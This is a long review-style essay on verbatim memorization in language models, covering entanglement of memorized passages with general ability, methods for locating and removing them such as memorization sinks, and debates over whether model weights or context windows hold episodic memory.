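A model that is good at English can predict many of the words in a passage, so it does not have to store them all. It may store only what it could not have predicted, and it may do so by adjusting weights that it also uses for other text. In that case, which researchers call entanglement, there is no separate memory to delete, and removing the passage will do some harm to everything else the model does.

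In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) make the strongest case that memorized text shares its machinery with general ability. They trained small models on stories and then tried to remove the memorized ones. One of their two methods removed random strings with little harm to the model, but neither could cleanly remove ordinary stories.

### Searching for one passage's neurons

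The methods came from an earlier attempt to find where a model stores a single passage. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024) compared five ways of scoring how much each of a model's neurons contributes to a given passage. A neuron is a unit inside an MLP layer that responds to a pattern in the layer's input and, when active, adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output.

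Their first test planted memories in known neurons. The researchers took sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, because the models' training data was too old to include them. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of neurons and trained only those neurons' output patterns until the model had memorized the sentence. All five methods found the planted neurons far more often than chance. The best was Hard Concrete, which learns an on-off mask over all the neurons at once. When the memory was planted in 0.1% of the neurons, the 0.5% that Hard Concrete ranked highest included more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models.

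In the second test, Chang and colleagues looked for passages that the models had memorized in their original training. They deleted the 0.5% of neurons that scored highest for one passage and measured the drop, in percentage points, in the share of tokens predicted correctly. The table compares Hard Concrete with integrated gradients, which estimates a neuron's contribution by tracking how the output changes as the neuron's activity rises from zero.

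| Model | Method | Fall on the target passage | Fall on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT2-XL | Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |

Deleting the same number of random neurons lowered scores by at most 0.5 points, so the methods found neurons that mattered. But Hard Concrete, which erased more of the target passage, also did more harm to recall of other passages. In GPT2-XL, deleting the neurons for one mailing address damaged recall of other addresses, and deleting those for one quotation from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible affected recall of other such quotations. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method was imprecise or the model used the same neurons for related passages. The second explanation is somewhat more likely,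 because Hard Concrete usually found a memory when it had been planted in a few neurons.

### How much of a recited passage is ordinary prediction

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) compared models that differed only in whether they had been trained on certain passages. They took partly trained Pythia models, made two copies of each, and continued training both. They trained the control copy on only the normal data, and the other copy on the same data with new passages inserted at regular intervals. The new passages all came from web pages too recent to be in Pythia's training set.

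Models that had already trained for longer memorized longer stretches of text from the same number of exposures. In all but one comparison, they also memorized natural passages better than versions with the tokens shuffled. If models memorized by copying tokens into a separate store, it is not obvious why skill at English would help.

The researchers then replaced parts of the model's processing of the prompt with its processing of random text and checked whether the next memorized token changed. Some tokens did not depend on the prompt at all, and their share grew as the recitation went on. These tokens often depended on nearby grammar, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one.

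In the most direct test, Huang and colleagues copied internal states from the model that had memorized a passage into the control, which had never seen it. They used about 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized passages in models with 160 million weights. The control already predicted about a quarter of these tokens by itself. For the rest, the team measured how much of each layer's work the control's own weights could do:

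$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ is how often the control produces the memorized token when it receives the layer's output from the other model. The second rate, $p_{\text{in}}$, is how often it does so when it receives only the layer's input and has to compute the output with its own weights, and $p_{\text{none}}$ is the baseline rate when it receives neither. If the three rates were 60%, 40% and 10%, $R$ would be 30/50, or 60%.

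Most attention and MLP layers scored above 50%, which means that weights trained only on other text could often turn the borrowed input into the right token. A few lower layers scored only about 30%, and these probably hold much of the information specific to the passage. The technique could make the control produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row. These results suggest that some layers contribute information about the passage and general machinery turns it into words.

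Huang and colleagues also showed that some attempts to remove memorized text had worked less well than they seemed to. They tested three methods on passages that the small model GPT-Neo 125M could continue for 50 tokens. After gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign a passage a lower probability, the original prompt still produced 19 correct tokens on average. Prompts that started or stopped at a different point produced 35. For the two methods based on further training, the share of passages reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56% with the altered prompts. Deleting neurons worked better, but often left the model repeating itself. Part of the rise comes from taking the best result of about 1,000 altered prompts, some of which included up to 20 more tokens of the passage, though anyone trying to extract the text could do the same.

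### Natural stories and random strings

Ghosal and colleagues controlled from the start what their model memorized. They trained a transformer with about 344 million weights on short, simple stories from the TinyStories dataset. In one version, 20,000 stories appeared once and another 100 appeared 128 times each. The model memorized the repeated stories almost perfectly. In the other version, they attached strings of random tokens to 100 stories and repeated those 128 times.

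They then used Hard Concrete and integrated gradients to find and delete the neurons behind the memorized text. A good method would raise the loss on the memorized text without raising it on new stories. Both methods did more harm to new stories when the memorized text was natural. The contrast was sharper for integrated gradients, which removed random strings effectively with little harm to new stories but removed much less of the memorized natural stories. Hard Concrete did poorly on both kinds. *Disentangling Sequence Memorization and General Capability in Large Language Models*, an earlier account of the work, concludes that training does not isolate memorized text in particular neurons unless the text is highly atypical.

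This fits well with Huang and colleagues' results on shuffled passages. A model can memorize natural text more easily because it can reuse what it already knows, and the same reuse makes the text harder to remove. A random string allows less reuse, though perhaps still some. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on random sequences of two symbols store the individual sequences in their MLP layers. It also reports that their attention heads learn reusable representations of fragments of context, which makes further sequences easier to memorize.

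The TinyStories result is ambiguous because the new stories used to measure harm were very similar to the repeated ones. A model trained without the repeats did worse on these new stories, so the model trained with them had learned something general about stories from the texts it memorized. Part of the damage may be the loss of that general knowledge, rather than harm to abilities the model had learned elsewhere. The repeats also made up about two-fifths of all the stories the model saw, so memorizing them was a large part of its training.

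### Why training reuses general features

Ghosal and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why memorized text would be entangled with general ability. Suppose a model can fit a repeated story in two ways. It could respond to a feature found only in that story and leave everything else alone, so a developer could later delete the response without affecting other text. Or it could slightly adjust many of the features it already uses for English in general.

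When several settings of the weights fit the data equally well, gradient descent in simple networks tends to end at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Squaring makes one large change expensive and many small changes cheap. Let $W^*$ be the weights the network would have had without the story, $\Delta$ the change in output needed to memorize it, and $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ the strengths of the $k$ general features. The sums of squares for the separate and entangled solutions are then

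$$\|W_{\text{sep}}\|^2 = \|W^*\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2,$$

$$\|W_{\text{ent}}\|^2 \le \|W^*\|^2 + \frac{2\|\Delta\|}{k+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i + \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{k+1}.$$

If the story requires a change of size 4, the separate solution adds 16 to the sum of squares. The entangled solution can split the change into four parts of size 1, one for a new feature and one for each of three general features with strength 0.1. This adds at most 0.6 + 4 = 4.6, so training leads to the entangled solution. To erase the story, a developer would have to alter three features that the model also uses for other text.

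The proof applies to a two-layer network without the nonlinear steps that real networks have. It also assumes that both solutions are available and that the general features start out weak. It shows only that training will not arrive at the separate solution. This makes entanglement in a transformer plausible, but only removal experiments can provide evidence that it happens.

### Why masking gradients fails

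If training doesn't keep memorization separate, developers could try to force the separation. Ghosal and colleagues first tried masking gradients, a method closely modelled on gradient routing, which other researchers have used to confine knowledge of hazardous topics to part of a model. They divided the neurons in each MLP layer into a memorization group and a general group. Repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons, and all other stories updated only the general ones.

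The resulting model was worse at new stories than a normally trained one, even with all its neurons in place, because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons made the model even worse, and this extra damage grew during training.

The extra damage occurs because the general neurons learn to compensate for what the memorization neurons contribute. The mask prevents ordinary stories from updating the memorization neurons, but those neurons still contribute to every prediction. Suppose the right output for some ordinary word is 10 and the memorization neurons happen to add 2. Training then adjusts the general neurons until they add 8. If a developer deletes the memorization neurons, the output drops to 8, although the general neurons would have learned to produce 10 if trained alone.

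Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and they prove that it occurs in a simplified network. After $N$ further training steps of size $\eta$, the difference between the network with its memorization neurons deleted and one that never saw the memorized text is at least proportional to

$$N\eta\,(1-\eta)^N.$$

This lower bound rises for roughly the first $1/\eta$ steps and then falls towards zero, so the evidence that the dependence keeps growing in longer training comes from the experiment, not the proof.

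### Memorization sinks

The researchers' own remedy allows the general neurons to learn from every text, including the repeated ones. It also gives each text an extra set of neurons that most other texts leave alone. It works as follows:

1. Developers divide the neurons in each MLP layer into a shared group, which is always on, and a pool of "sink" neurons. In the TinyStories model, about 2,900 of each layer's 4,096 neurons were shared and about 1,200 were sinks.
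2. The training program gives every text an identifier, which stays the same each time the text comes up.
3. The identifier determines which sinks switch on for that text. In the TinyStories model this was 30% of the pool, or about 370 neurons per layer. The other sinks output zero and do not learn from the text.
4. Training otherwise proceeds as usual, and both the shared neurons and the active sinks learn from the text.
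5. After training, developers delete the whole pool of sinks.

The method relies on general knowledge being reinforced more often than exact wording. Many texts teach the model how stories usually go, so the shared neurons keep that knowledge. The model sees a particular story's wording only when that story appears, and in between, updates from other stories partly overwrite the wording in the shared neurons. Each of the story's sinks is off for about 70% of other texts, so the wording lasts longer there. When the story appears again, the sinks already predict much of it, so the loss is low and training changes the shared neurons only slightly toward memorizing it. Different texts also switch on different sinks, which makes the shared neurons less likely to depend on any of them.

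To check this explanation, Ghosal and colleagues trained models on data that repeated one story every 40 steps. Late in normal training, the loss on that story still swung widely as the model learned it, partly forgot it and learned it again. In models with sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower.

On TinyStories, the model with its sinks deleted predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose only to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so some memorization remained in the shared neurons.

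The researchers then trained two larger models, one with 360 million weights on a billion tokens and one with 1.7 billion weights on two billion tokens. Most of the data came from SlimPajama, a general training collection, and a small part was a repeated set of 5,000 TinyStories documents. After normal training, loss was much lower on these stories than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap at both sizes. Loss on new stories stayed close to its level under normal training and was no higher than in a model that saw each story only once.

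This is good evidence that entanglement results from the usual way of training and is not inevitable. But the method can't help with a model that already exists, and it depends on identifiers for repeated texts. In the TinyStories model, it still worked when 10% of repetitions carried the wrong identifier, but much less well at 50%. For the larger models, the identifier was a hash, a code computed from a document's exact tokens. A copy with one word changed would have a different hash and be treated as a new text.

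Ghosal and colleagues measured loss and did not test whether a determined user could still extract the stories. They also deleted all the sinks at once in every evaluation, so the experiments do not show that a developer could remove one chosen text and keep the rest. There are far fewer sinks than texts, so texts share them, and deleting one story's sinks would probably weaken the model's memory of others.

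### Passages a model may have guessed

Some passages may be hard to remove because the model never stored them. If it can predict a passage from general patterns, the only way to stop it from doing so is to damage its ability to use those patterns.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides memorized text into three types. It counts a passage as memorized if a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, produces exactly the next 32. A memorized passage with at least six copies in the training data counts as repeated text. One that continues a simple template, such as a numbered list or a repeating phrase, counts as reconstructed, since a model could produce it without having seen it. Everything else counts as rare text. Prashanth and colleagues compare recall of rare text to a person's episodic memory of something met only once. Rare text made up 4.49% of the memorized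 passages in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, and 11.34% in the largest, with 12 billion.

To test whether the types reflected real differences, the researchers built statistical models to predict which passages Pythia would memorize. Using a separate model for each type improved predictions overall, though they remained imprecise for rare text. Extra copies of a passage also made memorization more likely for rare text but had little effect for repeated text.

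The rare type contains whatever the other rules do not cover, and many of its passages may not be rare. Much of its natural-language text is legal or religious, which one would expect to be common. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that these passages are slightly different versions of familiar ones. Huang and colleagues found much the same when they read the memorized passages that seemed rarest in Pythia 6.9B. Of these, 54% followed templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, 21% were variants of other texts, 17% were number sequences or repetitions, and the remaining 8% combined common patterns. The model could produce some of them before it was trained on them.

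In *Guess or Recall?* (AAAI 2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested whether the three types correspond to different processing inside the model. Attention weights measure how strongly each token draws on each earlier token, and the weights for a passage form a grid that resembles an image. The researchers trained image-recognition networks to tell from these grids whether the model had memorized a passage and, if so, which type it was. They scored each scheme of categories by the F1 score of its worst category. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

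Prashanth and colleagues' scheme scored 64.7%, while a simpler scheme scored 89.0%. The simpler one sorts passages into three categories: those the model has not memorized, those it guesses and those it recalls. A passage counts as guessed if it follows a template or if its continuation overlaps heavily with the prompt. One example is a list of software packages in which each line repeats most of the line before. The training data contains only five copies of this list, so the older scheme counts it as rare text. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but after correcting for chance, the older scheme still scores only about 53% and the new one 84%.

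Dentan and colleagues conclude that rare-text memorization is not a distinct attention mechanism, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The networks labelled 67% of the rare passages correctly, where chance would be 25%, and most often mistook the rest for reconstructed text. The rare type therefore looks like a mixture of guessed passages and others. The guessed category is also easier to identify in this test, because its definition depends on repetition, which shows up directly in attention weights. The study covered only Pythia models and did not examine MLP layers, where a model might store wording that attention weights do not reveal.

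Guessed passages depended mainly on attention in the lower layers, while recalled passages depended mainly on links between neighbouring tokens in the last few layers. Dentan and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies traced memorization to different layers.

Verbatim output is therefore stronger evidence of recall when the passage is harder to guess. Fifty exact tokens from the middle of a novel are strong evidence, but fifty from a numbered index may show only that the model can continue a numbered sequence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out when verbatim output is valid evidence of memorization, and warns that people who cite extraction research in lawsuits do not always check whether the evidence meets that standard. The most direct check is to compare the model with one trained without the passage, as measures of counterfactual memorization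 do. Prashanth and colleagues accept that much of the text they classify as repeated or reconstructed might not count as memorized by that measure.

### Removing one passage or many

The curvature edit stopped nearly all exact recitation while leaving much of the model's general ability intact, which seems to contradict the evidence for entanglement. One reason for the difference is that Merullo and colleagues wanted to suppress memorized text in bulk, so damage to additional memorized passages served their goal. When Chang and colleagues deleted the neurons for one passage in Pythia 6.9B, the 14.7-point fall on other memorized passages counted as a failure. A developer who wants to remove one person's address but keep a famous speech has to meet this stricter standard. Merullo and colleagues themselves describe memorization as hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed.

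*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also treats memorized passages as a group. It prunes redundant attention heads, which suppresses verbatim memorization, and measures success by how many passages from a large memorized sample the model can still reproduce.

The experiments also differ in how much forgetting they require, because a model can stop reciting a passage exactly while still predicting it much better than new text. A model that gives each token of a passage a probability of 93% will rarely recite 48 tokens in full, but its loss on the passage is only about 0.07 per token. The unedited OLMo-2 7B has a perplexity of 19 on ordinary text, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.9 per token. By the measure that Ghosal and colleagues used, the model would therefore still have almost all of its advantage on the memorized text.

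The curvature edit did not cleanly separate memorized text from general ability either, since it damaged arithmetic and knowledge of rarer facts. The averaging argument behind it also depends on each memorized passage using directions that little other text uses. This is more plausible for a random string or an odd piece of web code than for a simple story, which can reuse features needed for every other story. Applying the curvature edit to the TinyStories models and measuring the loss on repeated and new stories would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods and how much from the kind of text.

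## The view that a model's weights hold no episodic memory

Deleting weights can show how a model reproduces a passage, but not whether the weights link that passage to the occasion when the model was trained on it. A third group of researchers thinks the weights contain no such link. In their view, the weights hold semantic memory and procedural memory, which is memory for skills such as writing a sonnet or fixing a program. They think episodic memory exists only in the context window or in an external store that a program can search.

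*Integrated Episodic and Semantic Memory via Modulating Transformer FeedForward Layers* (ICML 2026) describes much of this view as widely accepted before arguing against it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), AI agents typically keep episodic memory outside the weights, in a database of past conversations and attempted tasks. A program adds the entries most similar to the current task to the context window. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that the terms "episodic" and "semantic" are useful to designers but are not evidence that a model's memory is equivalent to a person's.

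### Three premises

The argument for the view has three premises:

1. Episodic memory ties its content to a particular occasion.
2. Training combines the effects of many texts in the same weights and keeps no separate record of each.
3. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, which it can do without registering when or where it met the text.

The first premise follows Tulving's criteria. A single weight illustrates the second. If one text raises the weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.1, it ends up 0.2 higher, the same as if each text had raised it by 0.1, so the total does not reveal what each text contributed. But a model has billions of weights, and together they can preserve far more about individual texts than any one of them can. We know this because some models can recite a novel.

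The third premise needs a qualification, because many texts state their own date and publisher, and a model that predicts those words well has learned them. It might have learned, for example, that a certain newspaper ran a story on a certain day. This is still a fact about the story, and it doesn't indicate when in training the model processed the text.

The premises make the conclusion plausible but do not prove it. Training could leave a record of individual training episodes as a by-product, and researchers have found traces of training order in models' internal activations. The case for the view therefore depends on what models can do with text that appeared only in their training data.

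### The order of passages in a book

Psychologists often test episodic memory by asking which of two events came first. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, adapted this test to books. They showed a model two passages of 20 or 50 words and asked which appeared earlier in the book. The 36,000 pairs came from nine books that had only recently entered the US public domain, so the models had probably not trained on them. Without access to the books, all 11 models scored below 60%, where chance is 50%. When the prompt included an excerpt containing both passages, nearly all the models tested scored about 77% or more, and the best reached 95%.

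The researchers then tried to put the books into the weights by training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the text in chunks of 5,000 words, mixed with unrelated instruction-following examples. They trained control models on the instruction examples alone. The models trained on the books had much lower perplexity on the test passages than the controls, so they had learned something about the wording, but they were no better than the controls at choosing which passage came first. The probability they gave to the right answer rose very slightly after one pass through the data, but practice with long texts could explain that.

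People can do the task from long-term memory, though not very well. In a test of 155 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* an average of 7.5 days earlier, readers given 50-word passages chose correctly 64% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 76% when the passages were more than 25,000 words apart.

Pink and colleagues conclude that the weights of current models support semantic but not episodic memory. Their study is the most direct evidence for this view, but the training was light. The models went through the books five times, in fewer than 100 updates, and may not have been able to recite much of them. Since no training example was longer than 5,000 words, a model would have had to work out the order of more distant passages from chapter headings or the plot. The test also covers the order of passages within a book, which is the order in which a human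 reader experiences them. A training program usually shuffles its examples, so a model may well be trained on chapter 20 before chapter 2.

### Knowledge that a model has but cannot use

A model can fail a question even though it has learned everything the answer requires. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares this with old experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but hurried to the right places when they later needed them. The paper argues that language models mostly lack this ability, because training teaches them what a text makes explicit but often not what it implies.

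For example, a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually answer "Who did Plato teach?" but not "Who taught Aristotle?" If the sentence is in the context window, the model can answer both.

To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on invented relations among 1,000 entities. The training data contained 20,000 relations and the reverse of all but 200 of them, so it included many examples of reversal. On the 200 missing reversals, the models scored close to zero. Another model had an "oracle", a retrieval system that always put at least one relevant training text into the context window, along with some irrelevant ones. This model got most of the missing reversals right.

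In a second experiment, the models learned thousands of codebooks, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. For some symbols, the training data included the definition but never a message that used it. The models could reproduce these definitions from memory, but could use them to encode a message only when the codebook was in the prompt.

These results support part of the view, because models could use a past experience flexibly when its text was in the context window but not when they had learned it in their weights. However, they weaken the evidence from the order of passages. A model can fail the question about Aristotle and still have semantic memory of who Plato taught. The books don't contain questions about which of two passages came first, so a model that fails such a question may likewise hold information that the question does not retrieve.

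A model that can recite a definition could write it into the context window before applying it. The weights would then store the definition, and the model would use it in the context window. Pink and colleagues took the first token of each answer from the models they had trained on the books, so those models could not write anything out before answering.

Retrieval has limits. A real system has to find the right text among many, whereas the oracle did this automatically. The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. When the researchers removed training texts that contained both a relation and its reverse, even the model with the oracle got only about 12% of the missing reversals right. In a dataset where similar entities shared many properties, models without retrieval did fairly well on reversals, because associations were often enough to identify the answer.

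### A time code in the context window

If the context window is an episodic store, a model should be able to retrieve both what happened in it and when. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism that does this. They put the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* into the context windows of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and asked about the order of 296 pairs of passages. They compared the models' answers with the judgements of 97 people who had recently read the book.

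People did little better than chance on passages close together, and improved as the distance grew. Both models showed the same pattern, reaching at least 70% accuracy on passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance. To check whether the models were inferring the order from the plot, the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. The models did about as well on the shuffled versions, so they were probably relying on something other than the plot.

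The researchers traced much of this ability to a single attention head in each model. It works in three steps:

1. As the model reads the novel, the head stores a vector for each token. Along one direction, these vectors change with position in the text and so form a time code.
2. When a passage appears again in the question, the head attends back to where it appeared in the novel and retrieves the stored vectors, including the time code.
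3. Later parts of the model can then use the codes for the two passages to judge which came first.

To check that the model depends on this code, Pink and colleagues removed it from the head's output while the model was reading the two passages in the question. If $o$ is the output and $\hat{w}$ is the direction of the time code, with length 1, the edited output is

$$\tilde{o} = o - (o \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

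The edit set each output's component along $\hat{w}$ to zero and changed nothing else, so outputs measuring 3 and 8 along $\hat{w}$ would both measure 0. The edit reduced accuracy by 10–15%, to near chance. In the smaller model, removing the corresponding direction from any other head did not have this effect. Multiplying the time code by 1.75 instead raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%.

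The code is not specific to one book, since the researchers identified its direction using a long list of random nouns. They found little sign of it in a model with random weights, so models probably acquire it in training. This fits the third view well, because the weights contain a general procedure for marking and retrieving positions, while the events and their time codes are in the context window.

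However, the code records a place in the current text rather than a date, and it disappears when the text leaves the context window. Developers can supply dates in words. *Echo* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a time stamp to each round of a conversation, but still tested its "episodic memory" model with all the earlier dialogue in context.

Researchers also disagree about whether the context window counts as episodic memory. In 2024, Pink and colleagues argued that it is more like a very large working memory, which in people holds what they are thinking about at the moment. A person has to retrieve an old experience before attending to it, whereas a model can attend to everything in its context directly. They also pointed out that accuracy falls as the context grows. The best model they tested, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 95% with excerpts of up to 2,500 words but 79% with excerpts of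 10,000 or 20,000 words.

### Words given and words generated

Who wrote what is also part of an occasion, and a conversation contains plain evidence of it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can use that evidence. Reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. In some trials, a model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In others, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. It then had to judge whether it had been given the second word or had supplied it itself.

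When this question came straight after the word, all six models identified their own words perfectly. Their accuracy on words from outside ranged from about chance to perfect, and most of the errors came from models that had not copied the word correctly.

In a second experiment, the models worked through all the word pairs before answering any questions about source. The table shows their average accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

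| Condition | Own words | Given words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Feedback after each answer | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models too often answered that a word had been given to them. This bias raised their accuracy on given words and pushed it below chance on their own words. Feedback removed the bias on average but did not make the models better at telling the two kinds of word apart. Results varied widely between models, and one tended to reverse its answers when it received feedback.

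The earlier exchange was in the conversation history, so the models did not have to recover it from their weights. Evidently, a model may not reliably report the source of a word even when its context window contains that source. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the result counts against treating the context window as an episodic memory merely because it contains a record of events.

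### Writing episodes into weights

One reply to the third view is that models sometimes recite texts that appeared only a few times in their training data, which looks like memory of a particular item. This evidence is weak because many supposedly rare passages are templates or variants of common texts. Even a clear case would show memory of the wording, not of the training episode.

The more serious reply is that the second and third premises describe how developers usually train models, not what weights can hold. *Integrated Episodic and Semantic Memory* introduces Hypermem, a system that writes new text into the weights of a model's feed-forward (MLP) layers. It uses a hypernetwork, which produces weights or weight changes for another network. As the hypernetwork reads a text, it turns the content into targeted changes to the feed-forward weights. The model can then recall the information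 without the text in its context.

The researchers trained the hypernetwork in advance to help the model continue texts and retrieve associated items, so it needs no further training for new texts. Hypermem did better than earlier systems of this kind at retrieving memories, answering questions about long texts and adapting to a user's personal information. *SHINE*, another ICML paper from 2026, also describes a hypernetwork that converts a text into changes to a model's weights in a single pass.

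The line between context and weights is also less sharp than the third view suggests. An appendix to *vSFT* (2026) draws on work that treats attention as an MLP layer with temporary weights. In simplified form, the two compute

$$\text{attention: } \sum_i s_i\,v_i, \qquad \text{MLP: } \sum_i f(x \cdot a_i)\,b_i.$$

In attention, $v_i$ is the vector stored for token $i$, and $s_i$ is larger when that token better matches the current query. In an MLP layer with input $x$, $a_i$ is the pattern neuron $i$ responds to, $f$ is a simple function, and $b_i$ is the pattern the neuron adds to the output. Each token in the context therefore acts rather like an extra neuron. The main difference is that the MLP patterns are learned in training and persist, while the attention patterns come from the current text and are lost once it is no longer in the context.

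Developers can also avoid mixing episodes together. Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, analyse a method that gives each episode its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. If $W_0$ is an original weight matrix, the model uses

$$W = W_0 + UV^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices that hold the new memory. A separate mechanism switches on the adapter that best fits the current cue. Experiments suggest that the number of extra weights needed to memorize a sequence grows only in proportion to its length, even when $U$ and $V$ are just two columns wide.

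In a simplified version of their theory, Stepanyants and colleagues also found that the adapter stores an event more strongly when the original model would not have predicted it. The new memory is separate from the old weights, but its strength depends on what the original model already predicts, as the evidence for shared machinery would suggest. However, an "episode" here is an ordered sequence that the model must reproduce from a cue. Unless the sequence includes its date or source, the adapter need not store either.

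*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a more practical system on long, simulated conversation histories. After each session, the system extracts the main facts about the user as time-stamped sentences, writes questions about them and trains an adapter for that user. During training, the original model answers the questions with the facts in its context, and the model with the adapter learns to match those answers without seeing the facts. The table compares this method with three others on 1,438 questions about eight users. For facts that the user never mentioned, the right response is to decline to answer.

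| Method | Basic facts | Facts never mentioned | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a text store | 33.8% | 89.1% | 47.8% |
| Extracted facts in context | 50.2% | 70.5% | 51.9% |
| Adapter, ordinary fine-tuning | 9.0% | 88.8% | 36.9% |
| Adapter, trained with a teacher | 54.3% | 81.7% | 59.9% |

Both adapters learned from the same material, but the one trained with a teacher recalled six times as many basic facts. Fang and colleagues also found that training on plain text, without questions, transferred poorly to answering questions. In 2024, Pink and colleagues trained their models on the plain text of the books and then tested them with questions. The failure they observed may therefore be due as much to the training method as to any limit on what weights can store.

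Memory in weights still has drawbacks. The adapter gradually lost older sessions, while retrieval from the text store barely worsened. It also couldn't detect when the user had never mentioned something, and declined to answer only because its training included examples of declining. When Fang and colleagues checked the adapter's answers against a text store and replaced the doubtful ones, overall accuracy rose by 6.2 points. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes another combined system, which pairs a fixed-size adapter with a separate channel for retrieving episodes. A fixed-size adapter cannot keep every detail as conversations accumulate.

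Most of Fang and colleagues' questions concern facts about a user, not the conversation in which the user mentioned them. The results show that a model can incorporate dated experiences into its weights soon after they happen, which ordinary training does not do. They provide much less evidence that the model can recall the experiences themselves.

### Conscious re-living

Tulving's later definition of episodic memory requires consciously re-living an event, and none of these experiments tests whether a model does that. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, state that language models lack "lived episodic memory", which includes the sensory and emotional context of personally experienced events. This is part of their definition of terms, not an experimental result.

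Requiring conscious re-living gives no reason to locate episodic memory in the context window rather than the weights, because nobody has shown re-living in either. Anyone who locates it in the context window must therefore be using a functional definition, under which a model only has to store an event and later retrieve it with its time and source. A system such as Hypermem could also meet that definition with memory stored in its weights.

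## Whether exact wording and facts are learned separately

Specially built systems can write dated experiences into a model's weights, but ordinary training mostly leaves two things that researchers can measure: the exact wording of some passages and the facts that the training text states. There is strong evidence that a model can learn wording without usable facts. A model can probably also learn facts without the wording, though this is harder to show. If both are true, neither kind of learning requires the other.

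### Biographies that models recite but cannot use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave the standard demonstration that a model can learn the wording of a text without being able to use the facts in it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each one a six-sentence biography giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half. The answers were all in the training data, because the first stage of training included everyone's biography.

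When each person had only one biography, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the text with over 99% accuracy, but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did better on birth dates (33%), which always came first after the name. A model with 682 million weights, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Each kind of variety also helped by itself. Five wordings in a fixed order gave 41%, and the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

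To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations. In a model that had seen one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the last token before the employer's name, where it almost always succeeded. In a model trained on varied biographies, the probe could identify the employer before the text had stated any of the six facts. The first model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including details such as the person's birth date and university, while the second had linked it to the person's name. A question supplies the name but not the rest of the biography, so only the second model could answer.

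However, models can learn to answer questions about a person without seeing varied biographies of that person. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, models with one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about everyone else. Adding people with many varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one. Models can therefore learn from some texts how to store facts, and apply this to other texts.

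### The wording of the request

A model can learn a fact and still fail a question about it. To separate learning a fact from retrieving it, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia 410M in two stages. In the first stage, one copy learned 1,000 invented capitals as plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other learned the same capitals in five forms, including questions and short entries such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as plain statements.

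The researchers then tested both copies on the new capitals. Apart from the plain statement, none of the request forms in the table appeared in either copy's training data.

| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
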